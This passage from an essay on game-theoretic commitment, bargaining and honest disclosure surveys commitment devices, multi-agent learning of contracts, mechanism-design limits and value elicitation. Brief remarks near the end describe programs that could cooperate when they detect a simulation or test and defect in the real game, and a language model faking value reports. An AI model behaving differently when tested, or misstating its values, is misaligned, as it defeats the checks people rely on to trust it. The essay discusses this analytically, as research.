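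Discarding actions cannot produce mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma either, because when one town gives up the option to overfish, the other gains by keeping that option. However, Renou shows that commitment can lead to efficiency in a series of Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known end. An example with twenty seasons suggests why. Two towns that reason backwards from the last season overfish throughout and get 20 each. If Ashby discards every plan except GRIM, Brant's best response is to hold back for nineteen seasons and overfish in the last, which gives Brant 62 and Ashby 57. Ashby commits whether or not Brant does, but under GRIM its later actions depend on Brant's.

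### Commitments that refer to each other

For a single season, Ashby's and Brant's commitments have to depend on each other. Such commitments can contradict each other or leave the outcome unsettled. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each would have to be $50 below the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions is consistent with both commitments.

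In 1971 Nigel Howard avoided these contradictions with a hierarchy. At the lowest level players choose actions, and at each higher level they choose rules for responding to the choices one level down. Kalai and colleagues think its complexity may explain why it had few applications.

Their solution makes each commitment respond to the other player's commitment, not to the resulting action. Each player chooses a commitment device from a fixed list. A device must specify one action for every device on the other player's list, so any pair of devices produces exactly one pair of actions. For the shops, a newspaper could require every advertisement to state a posted price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and a rule of charging $50 less than the competitor's posted price, both sell at $450.

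Kalai and colleagues apply this to a divorcing couple who face a Prisoner's Dilemma and may each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate or be aggressive. With the payoffs of the fishing game, and his payoff first, the choices look like this:

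| | She: flexible lawyer | She: tough lawyer | She: alone, cooperates | She: alone, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He: flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| He: tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| He: alone, cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| He: alone, aggressive | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both hire flexible lawyers, they cooperate in a game they play only once. But both hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, since neither spouse can gain by changing lawyers alone.

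Commitment is voluntary in this model because each player can choose to play the original game without a lawyer, and the other side's device has no advance information about which action an uncommitted player will take.

The main theorem of Kalai and colleagues is that for every finite two-player game, there is a single list of voluntary devices whose equilibria cover every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least its floor. The folk theorem establishes the same range for patient players in repeated games, but here the players meet only once.

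In the proof, each player submits a lottery over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. As long as one player picks its number at random, the fractional part is random too, so the other player cannot rig the draw. If the players name different lotteries, both play their fallbacks, which each chooses to keep the other's payoff at the floor.

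The lottery matters when only one side can have the prize. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which a player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Fighting is dominant, so without commitments both fight. With commitment devices, they can agree on a fair draw worth an average of 5 to each, and a player who refuses can expect no more than 2. Powell worried that the loser of a draw might fight anyway, but the devices prevent this because the loser's device gives way even if the loser has changed its mind.

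Later work covers players with private information. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) proves a similar result under the added condition that no player gains by misrepresenting what they know. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* further expands the range of achievable outcomes by letting commitment devices reveal private information conditionally.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs, and they leave open who would build them. Because so many agreements are stable under the theorem, the parties must also bargain over which one to choose. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an estate agent's office with a vast number of contracts on file, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two would first have to discuss which one to sign. An agreement that suits the parties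 may also be bad for everyone else. For example, when every shop commits to matching its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for all of them.

### Agents that learn which commitments to make

Kalai and colleagues start from a ready-made list of devices. Other researchers have trained AI agents to work out which commitments to make through reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract, which transfers reward between agents depending on what happens, and let any other agent veto it. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 unit by defecting whatever the other does, so a contract that transfers 1.5 units from a defector to a cooperator makes cooperation dominant. This works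 like the deposit, except that the cooperator receives what the defector loses.

They also proved a general theorem about agents who can observe everything and contracts that can specify a payment for every combination of situation and actions. In every equilibrium whose threats are believable throughout, these agents achieve the highest possible total reward. But the proposer takes the whole gain. In the fishing game, mutual restraint is worth 6 in total and Brant would get 1 without a contract, so Ashby could propose terms that left Brant with 1 and gave Ashby 5. Letting both towns make proposals is not a simple fix, because the theorem can fail when more than one agent may propose.

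In practice, agents trained with standard methods often settled on poor contracts in the harder games. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore developed MOCA, a training method in which agents first play under random contracts to learn what each contract is worth, then learn which contracts to propose and accept. They tested it with two, four and eight agents in five games, including Harvest, where eating apples too quickly slows the growth of new ones. In the three more complex games, MOCA almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise everyone's total reward. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had enough space to stay out of each other's way and did best when trained separately. But the researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only one number, such as the payment for each piece of rubbish cleared from a river.

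*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* argues that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice, and has agents commit to actions instead. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they all carry out their proposals. Otherwise, each acts freely.

The training method, differentiable commitment learning, gives each agent separate policies for making proposals, deciding whether to commit, and acting without an agreement. When an agent adjusts its proposals, it considers how the change would affect the others' decisions to commit. It has access to the others' policies in one version of the method and has to estimate them in a decentralised version. An optional training term penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

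In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation, and they defected whenever there was no agreement. The decentralised version also reached cooperation, though less smoothly. Agents trained independently or with MOCA ended up defecting. Agents advised by a mediator trained to maximise total reward came second when the mediator was unconstrained. Christoffersen and colleagues had earlier reached full cooperation with MOCA in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The later paper attributes MOCA's failure to the lack of a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules, so the differences between methods may reflect contract design as much as learning.

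The new method also did best in a sixteen-step game on a grid, where each agent gains by moving towards the other's starting point but both do better if both stay away. In another game, one player gains 2 when the other sacrifices 1, so no single-step agreement benefits both. The agents learned to take turns once the researchers let them commit to several steps at a time.

The last test was a public goods game. Agents can contribute to a pool, which grows by half and benefits everyone, but each gains by leaving the others to contribute. If the agents share the pool equally and each can contribute up to 1 unit, the group can gain at most half a unit per agent.

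| Agents | Agreement rate | Total gain | Highest possible | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 0.997 | 1.0 | 4 hours |
| 3 | 99.4% | 1.491 | 1.5 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 99.6% | 1.989 | 2.5 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 99.1% | 3.659 | 5.0 | 32 hours |

The paper concludes that the method scales well. The agents did almost always agree, but the share of the possible gain they achieved fell from nearly all of it to about 73%. The total for five agents is close to what they would get if four contributed fully and one contributed nothing. Under such a plan, each contributor would gain 0.2 and the free rider would gain 1.2, so all five would have reason to accept a very uneven agreement.

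In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, the environment carries out the agreed actions, and in *Get It in Writing* it makes the agreed payments. The agents learned which commitments were worth making, but no agent could break one, so neither set of experiments tests whether a commitment is credible.

### When nobody can list the future cases

These agents also face a simpler task than negotiating a norm. The learning agents that commit to actions agree on the next step or the next few, so their agreements are more like a series of deals than a norm. The theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues requires a contract that can set a payment for every possible situation, but Ashby and Brant can't list everything that might happen on the lake in the next thirty years.

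Economists call an agreement with gaps of this kind an incomplete contract, and one problem it can cause is hold-up. Suppose the towns have agreed to split the lake's natural catch but didn't consider hatcheries. Brant could build one at a cost worth 3 tonnes of fish, and it would add 4 tonnes to the catch. Once Brant has spent the money, Ashby can demand half of the extra fish in return for not taking the rest. Brant expects to keep only 2 tonnes, which is less than the hatchery would cost, so it doesn't build, and the towns lose a project that would have left them 1 tonne better off overall.

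A larger deposit won't solve this, because the bank can punish only what it recognises as a breach. If Ashby keeps to its usual number of boats but starts using underwater lights to draw fish from Brant's side, it is unclear whether it has broken the rule. The towns will fight harder over that question when more money depends on the answer.

The parties can also agree only on what they will not do. Bade and colleagues describe a model by Oliver Hart and John Moore in which two parties rule out some outcomes in advance, wait until they know more, and then bargain over the rest. Without uncertainty, the parties in this model would have no reason to leave anything open. Ashby and Brant could rule out fishing during spawning and any split that gives either town less than 30% of the catch, and negotiate everything else each year. Limits like these are fairly easy to check, and the 30% minimum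 would also apply to hatchery fish.

A norm also has to hold in years when one party could gain by breaking it. In the 4-tonne year, keeping to the rule gives Ashby 2.4 tonnes when it could have landed 3. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* studies players who commit to treating outcomes in the same broad category as equally good. If Ashby really put 2.4 and 3 tonnes in one category, it would have no reason to break the rule that year. Brant would need evidence that Ashby thinks this way, and the paper suggests that social norms often help make such commitments credible.

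The towns could also commit to a way of deciding new cases, for example by agreeing to accept the lake council's rulings. Brant can check whether Ashby obeyed a ruling much more easily than whether it kept to the spirit of a norm. But this gives the council a lot of discretion, and both towns will want to influence who sits on it. The council will also need to know what the towns originally wanted from the norm. Once the hatchery has made the spawning ban unnecessary for protecting the stock, whether the ban should continue depends on how much Brant cares about quiet water for its festival, which Brant has an incentive to exaggerate.

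## How can an agent report its values so that others can trust the report?

If Brant exaggerates how much its festival matters, Ashby may concede too much. But false reports can also leave both towns worse off, because the towns can make good trades only if each knows what the other cares about.

Suppose the lake holds perch and trout, and the towns must divide the fishing rights to each. Ashby values all the perch at 8 and all the trout at 2, while Brant values the perch at 2 and the trout at 8. Half of either stock is worth half as much, and nobody may fish until the towns agree. If neither town knows the other's values, they might split both stocks evenly and get 5 each. If both report their values honestly, Ashby takes the perch, Brant takes the trout, and each gets 8. This division is also the Nash bargaining solution.

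### Why a false report can pay

Now suppose a mediator asks for the towns' values and applies the Nash solution to whatever they report. Brant answers honestly, but Ashby reports 4 for the perch and 6 for the trout. By those numbers Ashby would do rather badly with the perch alone, so the mediator adds a share *y* of the trout, chosen to maximise

(4 + 6*y*) × 8(1 − *y*).

The product is largest at *y* = 1/6. Ashby's true payoff is then 8 + 2/6, or about 8.33, and Brant's falls to 6.67. Brant loses more from the lie than Ashby gains, so the total drops from 16 to 15.

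Brant can misreport in the same way, by giving 6 for the perch and 4 for the trout. If both towns lie, the mediator concludes that Ashby prefers trout and Brant prefers perch, and gives each town the fish it values less.

| | Brant honest | Brant lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby honest | 8, 8 | 6.67, 8.33 |
| Ashby lies | 8.33, 6.67 | 2, 2 |

This is Chicken again, because each town does best to lie if the other is honest and to be honest if the other lies. To gain by lying, a town must also guess well about the other side. If Ashby exaggerated too much and reported 1 and 9 to an honest Brant, the mediator would give it five-eighths of the trout and no perch, which is worth only 1.25 to Ashby.

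### Talk that nobody can check

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Dynamic Information Design* (2020) explains that the speaker in such models chooses what to say after learning its private information, and cannot commit. Brant could have committed by hiring a surveyor beforehand and binding itself to publish whatever the surveyor found.

Cheap talk can still convey some information. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker whose goal differs slightly from the listener's. Suppose the festival needs between 0 and 40 days without fishing, every length is equally likely, and only Brant knows the true figure. Ashby is willing to grant exactly what the festival needs, but Brant would like four days more. Each town's loss grows with the square of the difference between the number of days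 granted and the number it wants.

If Ashby believed precise claims, Brant would always add four days, so only a vague claim can be credible. Brant can say it needs a "short" closure when the true figure is below 12 days and a "long" one otherwise, and Ashby can respond with 6 days to "short" and 26 to "long". If Brant needs exactly 12 days, it wants 16, which is equally far from both responses. If it needs less, it prefers the short closure, and if it needs more, it prefers the long one, so it never gains by lying. This conversation can support at most two messages. If Brant wanted ten or more extra days, Ashby could learn nothing from its claims, as with Fearon's bluffing states.

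### Limits on every bargaining procedure

The towns could also exchange sealed bids, haggle for a month or hire a mediator. There are too many possible procedures to check one by one, but the revelation principle makes that unnecessary. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains the reasoning. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask each party in confidence for its true valuation, work out what that party would have done in the equilibrium, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained in the original game by acting as if it had a different valuation, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

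A procedure with honest reports can therefore achieve anything that any other procedure can achieve in equilibrium. This does not imply that people are honest in ordinary bargaining. The parties report honestly to the coordinator because it makes the strategic adjustments to their reports that they would otherwise make themselves.

Myerson and Satterthwaite used this to prove the limit mentioned earlier: without a subsidy, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens and no others do. The proof also assumes that the traders are risk-neutral and bargain over a single indivisible object. It assumes that their valuations are independent, and that each can fall anywhere in a known range that overlaps with the other's.

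Suppose Brant owns a mooring that Ashby wants to buy, and each town's valuation is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the mooring always went to the town that valued it more, the average gain from trade would be 1/6. But to stop Ashby from understating its valuation and Brant from overstating its own, an efficient procedure must give each town an average gain of 1/6. These gains total 1/3, twice what trade produces, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6.

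Without the subsidy, the towns might use a double auction. Each names a price, and if Ashby's is at least as high as Brant's, they trade at the average of the two prices. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller who values the item at *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer who values it at *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the mooring is worth 0.5 to Brant and 0.7 to Ashby, Brant asks for about 0.58 and Ashby offers 0.55, so they don't trade even though Ashby values the mooring more.

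In this equilibrium the towns trade only when *b* exceeds *s* by at least 1/4. Differences of size *d* occur with density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The towns miss seven out of every sixteen worthwhile trades, but those trades have the smallest gains, so the towns still get about 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary procedure can do better in this case. The double auction also has a much worse equilibrium, in which Brant always asks for 1, Ashby always offers 0, and they never trade. Neither town can gain by changing its price alone.

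The assumption about ranges matters too. In an example from the same paper, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, produces every worthwhile trade and no others. But if there is even a small chance of any valuation in between, no procedure can guarantee that result.

Norms usually cover several things at once, which can make efficient agreement easier or harder. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the theorem to two different assets that the parties can exchange for money. Suppose the lake's harbour has two halves that are worth more together than apart. Fully efficient trade is impossible if Ashby owns both, as in the original theorem, but it can become possible if each town owns one half, because each may pay a high price for the other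 half. When the assets partly replace each other, efficient trade becomes possible only if one party owns both. This last result depends on cases where the owner would be better off without one of the assets, such as a patent that costs more in fees than it adds in value.

Repetition can also encourage honesty. Figueroa and Skreta cite work by Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein, among others, in which linking many independent decisions gets close to efficiency. Suppose each town expects first choice of fishing grounds to matter greatly in about half of all seasons. A twenty-season norm could let each town claim urgent need ten times. A false claim would use up one that the town might want later. This method suits norms better than single deals, although the towns must know roughly how often real need arises.

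### Reports backed by evidence

All these limits assume that a town with one valuation can pass for a town with another. Verifiable disclosure removes that possibility because a town may show its evidence or stay silent, but it cannot produce evidence for something false.

Sometimes the option of disclosing a value is enough to reveal it, whatever it is, which economists call full unravelling. Suppose the festival is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4 tonnes of fish to Brant, with equal probability, and Ashby will concede whatever it believes the festival is worth. If Ashby inferred nothing from silence, it would concede 2.5 tonnes to a silent Brant, so Brant would show its accounts if the true figure were 3 or 4. Ashby would then take silence to mean 1 or 2 and concede only 1.5, so Brant would also disclose a 2. Ashby can now infer that a silent Brant has a 1.

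Unravelling can stop early. If Brant has a 2 and must give up 0.6 tonnes for an audit, proving the 2 leaves it with 1.4 tonnes, less than the 1.5 it gets by staying silent. Unravelling can also fail if Ashby isn't sure that Brant has any evidence, because a lack of evidence could then explain Brant's silence.

Another obstacle is that the evidence may reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong, and it can make one offer before fighting starts.

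A strong Country 2 will accept any share of at least 0.6, and a weak one will accept 0.2. Country 1 keeps 0.4 for certain if it offers 0.6. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when Country 2 is weak and fights a war worth 0.2 to it when Country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.44. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, and a strong Country 2 goes to war.

Inspectors could confirm that the army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would launch a sneak attack if it knew where the weak point was, but would not risk one on a guess. Suppose such an attack would reduce Country 2's payoff by 0.15. If a strong Country 2 let the inspectors in, Country 1 would offer it 0.6 and then attack, leaving it with 0.45. War is worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

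### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to. They take the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues, which respond to the other player's device, and add a rule about whom to tell. The game then runs as follows:

1. Each player learns its own private information, called its type.
2. All players choose their devices at the same time.
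3. Each device checks the others. If they are the agreed ones, the players disclose their types to one another and carry out the actions agreed for those types.
4. If one player has chosen a different device, the others share information among themselves, tell that player nothing, and punish it as severely as they can.

In the war example, Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device commits Country 1 to offer a share equal to Country 2's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong Country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1's average rises from 0.44 to 0.46, because it gains slightly more from avoiding war with a strong opponent than it loses by giving a weak one a larger share.

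A weak Country 2 would benefit from passing as a strong one and receiving 0.7. In Françoise Forges's earlier model, where players could commit but not verify types, this incentive would rule out the agreement. Here the agreement remains possible because Country 2 cannot fake the inspection.

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each type of each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it while keeping their own types secret. No other outcomes are possible in equilibrium. The same method avoids the inefficiency described by Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. If Ashby and Brant can verifiably disclose what the mooring is worth to them, and commit to splitting any gain equally, they can make every worthwhile trade and gain the full 1/6.

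The result depends on strong assumptions. Each player must be able to prove its exact type, the devices must reliably bind their owners, and all players must start from the same probabilities about one another's types. The players also need a trusted shared source of randomness, though not a mediator. As with the theorem of Kalai and colleagues, they must still agree on one of many attainable outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that neural networks trained by different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

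These devices recognise only the exact devices agreed on, so a second construction uses computer programs that check how the others behave instead of looking for identical code. To avoid checking each other forever, the programs have a small probability ε at each level of disclosing and cooperating without completing the check. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 0.01.

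Showing the other side a program can reveal the private information in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or placing copies of the agents in a sealed box where the copies can inspect each other. The box would release only what the agents' devices agreed to disclose, and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything more.

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier and longer version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that Country 2 would need no conditions if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. A strong Country 2 would gladly give that proof, so a refusal would show that Country 2 was weak.

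But they also describe a case where voluntary disclosure fails even though neither side has a weak point to hide. Two firms bid for a prize, and both must pay their bids. Each firm's valuation is a private number *v* between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its valuation, and each bids *v*²/2 and expects to gain *v*²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. A firm with a valuation of 0.8 would then expect to gain almost 0.64 instead of 0.32.

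### Reporting values instead of numbers

An inspector can count soldiers but has no similar way to measure how much a town cares about its festival. Edelman and colleagues offer their value-based commitments as an alternative to revealing utility functions or source code. Revealing source code works only for software, and they think revealing utility functions works only for narrow agents that actually have them.

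Brant might say in its value report that it needs people on both shores to hear the evening prayers and visitors to cross the water safely. It might add that it will not ask neighbours to stop work on days without a ceremony. Ashby could then offer to keep its engines off for three evenings instead of stopping all fishing for weeks.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* similarly presents conflict as a search for a deal that fails because the parties consider little beyond payments and transfers of property. Finding a better deal beyond those options would not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which is about how well the parties can choose among deals they already know.

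Moral graph elicitation is the best-developed method for putting values into a usable form. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents it as a way to collect values that could guide an AI model. The paper defines values by what people pay attention to when they choose, excluding anything that is only a means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend may check that it is open, which is only a means to an end, and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, which reflects a value.

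The method has two stages. First, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult question. If someone answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks when they have lived by it, what they look for when deciding whether it is right, or what a person they admire would notice. The interview produces a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The cards distinguish values that share a name, such as honesty, which may mean matching claims to the evidence for one person and speaking from the heart when it feels risky for another.

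In the second stage, participants read stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and judge whether they have become wiser. A value counts as wiser in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, perhaps because it balances the old value with another concern. When most participants agree, the method draws an arrow from the old value's card to the new one's, and the cards and arrows together form the moral graph. An algorithm then ranks the values, giving more weight to arrows from values that others have judged wise.

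Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and politics. They asked about abortion, parenting and the weapons carried by the January 6th rioters. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was fairly placed.

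These are good results for a way of describing values, but the participants were not bargaining and had nothing to gain by lying. Klingefjord and colleagues think values cards are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" than slogans, because people learn what to attend to by living according to a value. In their test, participants who opened with ideological statements were as likely as others to feel that their card expressed what they cared about. That suggests the interview can elicit values from people who start with slogans, but the test didn't measure honesty. Klingefjord and colleagues claim robustness only for well-meaning participants and say that malicious ones would require other measures.

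The protection may also be weaker for AI agents, because a language model can write a detailed and convincing card for a value it has never acted on. And a moral graph does not show how many perch are worth one trout, which the towns would still have to settle before applying the Nash solution.

### Catching a false claim of principle

A negotiator can check a party's claim of principle against its record. Klingefjord's chatbot asks participants for a story about a time when they lived by a value, and a negotiator could ask for the same thing and then verify it. The most useful cases are those where the party gave something up to follow the value. If Brant's own boats have stayed in harbour during the festival for thirty years, including years when fish were scarce, its claim is much easier to believe.

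Another check is to offer a choice that a sincere town and a pretender would make differently. Suppose three quiet evenings are worth 5 tonnes of fish to Brant if it is devout, but only 1 tonne if it is using the festival as a bargaining chip. If Ashby offers either the quiet evenings or 2 tonnes of fish, a sincere Brant takes the evenings and a pretender takes the fish. But if the pretender expects that taking the fish will expose it and lead Ashby to withdraw other concessions worth 3 tonnes, it will choose the evenings too.

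A test therefore works best when the agent does not recognise it. DiGiovanni and Clifton face the same problem with programs that simulate each other. A program that detected that it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game, so they hide from each program whether it is being simulated.

The revelation principle also applies to interviews about values. If a pretender can give every answer that a sincere agent would give, without extra effort or penalty, then a long conversation about values is a bargaining procedure with the same limits as any other. Value reports can overcome those limits only if lying is harder or more heavily penalised than telling the truth. Records, hidden tests or an aversion to lying may achieve this, but a more expressive vocabulary alone does not.

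### When honesty is exploited

Even a report that everyone believes can hurt the agent that makes it. In a variant of the perch and trout example, the towns split both stocks evenly if talks fail, and each gets 5. Ashby truthfully reports that it values the perch at 8 and the trout at 2, and Brant then makes a final offer. Brant can offer five-eighths of the perch and keep everything else. Ashby gets 5, the same as without a deal, and Brant gets 8.75. If Brant had been less sure of Ashby's values, it would have had a reason to offer more, to reduce the risk that Ashby would refuse.

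*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where one party has private information about its type, and the other, if it learns that type, can set terms that leave the first party no better off than walking away. In some equilibria, the party with private information does worse than it would if it had no evidence to disclose. One reason to fear this is that a town that could publish its accounts but doesn't may look as though it has something to hide.

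Value reports may be even riskier, because they explain why something matters as well as how much. Once Ashby knows that Brant needs quiet on three particular evenings, it knows when a threat to start its engines would hurt most. Conditional disclosure offers the strongest protection, since Brant could withhold its report until Ashby had committed, in a way Brant can verify, not to use the report to make such threats.

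Where the towns lack such commitments, they can instead reveal less about their values. Suppose they agree that each will name only the fish it prefers. If they name different fish, each gets all of the one it named, and if they name the same fish, they split both stocks evenly. If Ashby honestly names perch, it gets 8 when Brant names trout and 5 when Brant names perch. If Ashby lies and names trout, it gets 5 and 2 respectively. Honesty is therefore best for Ashby whatever Brant names, and Brant never learns how strongly Ashby prefers perch.

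Under this rule, the towns find the trade worth 8 to each, but they miss others. If Brant valued the perch at 6 and the trout at 4, both towns would name perch and get 5 each. Giving Ashby five-sixths of the perch, and Brant the remaining perch and all the trout, would raise Ashby's payoff to 6.67 and still leave Brant with 5, but the towns could find that trade only by revealing how strong their preferences are.

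## How should an agent reason about a counterpart that is bound by a commitment?

Suppose both towns have promised to hold back for one season. Neither has posted a deposit, and neither can watch the other's boats. Ashby believes what Brant says about its values, but it still has to predict what Brant will do.

If Brant recalculates its advantage each time it acts, Ashby can easily predict that Brant will overfish. Overfishing gets Brant 5 instead of 3 if Ashby holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if Ashby overfishes. Ashby can treat Brant's choice as fixed and respond by overfishing too.

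But Brant may be a commitment-bound reasoner, an agent whose choice follows from a commitment or a fixed decision procedure instead of a fresh calculation of advantage. Ashby then has to find out what Brant's rule is and work out what it requires. If the rule is to hold back with towns that hold back, Ashby can't predict Brant's choice first and then choose its own action, because Brant's choice depends partly on how Ashby chooses.

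### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier based a theory of morality on agents of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) describes the two types of agent Gauthier compared. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if doing so has the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser is disposed to do its part in a joint plan if the plan gives it roughly what a fair bargain would, and no less than it would get if everyone acted individually. It acts on this disposition only if, given how likely the others are to cooperate, it expects to do better by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated.

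In the fishing game, suppose Ashby thinks Brant will hold back with probability *c*. If Ashby holds back, it expects 3*c*. A constrained maximiser compares this with the payoff of 1 it would get if both overfished, so it holds back when *c* is above 1/3. A straightforward maximiser compares it with the 1 + 4*c* it would expect from overfishing, which is always larger, so it overfishes. A constrained maximiser gives up some gains, but it does not cooperate with towns it expects to overfish.

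Ashby also needs to know what Brant considers fair. For two parties, Gauthier's bargaining rule normally gives the same answer as Kalai and Smorodinsky's. With Brant's small ice house, that answer was 7 tonnes for Ashby and 3 for Brant. A constrained Ashby might not consider itself bound by a norm that gave it much less than 7.

If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constrained maximisers would do better than straightforward ones. They would get 3 with one another and 1 with everyone else, while straightforward maximisers would always get 1. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether constrained maximisers still do better depends partly on how accurate those judgements are.

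Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 1 for exploiting the other player, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, there is a probability *q* that it mistakes the other for a fellow cooperator and is exploited. Otherwise both players defect and get 1/3.

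A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 from each successful cooperation and loses 1/3 each time it is exploited, so its expected payoff is

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 when it exploits someone, so its expected payoff is

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first is larger when *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, the chance of mutual recognition must be more than three times the chance of being exploited. If only a tenth is constrained, it must be more than eleven times the chance of being exploited. With the payoffs of the fishing game, the threshold for an evenly divided population is 2.5 instead of 3.

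This calculation takes the population as given. If *p* is five times *q*, constrained maximisers do better when they make up more than a quarter of the population and worse when they make up less. If people switch to whichever disposition is doing better, a population with few constrained maximisers will lose the ones it has. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) makes the related criticism that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions rationally, the newcomer cannot take their choices as fixed.

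Franssen also adds accidental exploitation to the model. One constrained maximiser may recognise another without being recognised in return, and so cooperate while the other defects. With the payoffs above, one party then gets 1 and the other 0. Their average payoff is 1/2, which is only halfway down from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Some critics, including Binmore, think that by definition a rational player cannot cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the payoffs already include everything it cares about. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, replies that payoffs can represent what a player would choose when no other rational agent is involved. Ashby may prefer 5 to 3 in that sense and still cooperate in the game. The definition of a payoff then can't settle whether it should. Sugden's reading fits Gauthier, who thought people should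 maximise individually by default and switch to cooperative reasoning roughly when individual maximising would leave them with an outcome that everyone could improve on.

### Can it be rational to keep the promise when the time comes?

Ashby may benefit from having a disposition and still have no reason to act on it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational when an armed robber threatens him, so that the robber's threats no longer work. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

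Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) sharpens the problem. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will arrive in the morning, and it is yours whether or not you drink. By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink. But if you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you can form the intention.

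Once Ashby's boats have stayed in harbour for the season, Brant is in much the same position. It benefited from seeming likely to hold back, and it would now benefit from overfishing.

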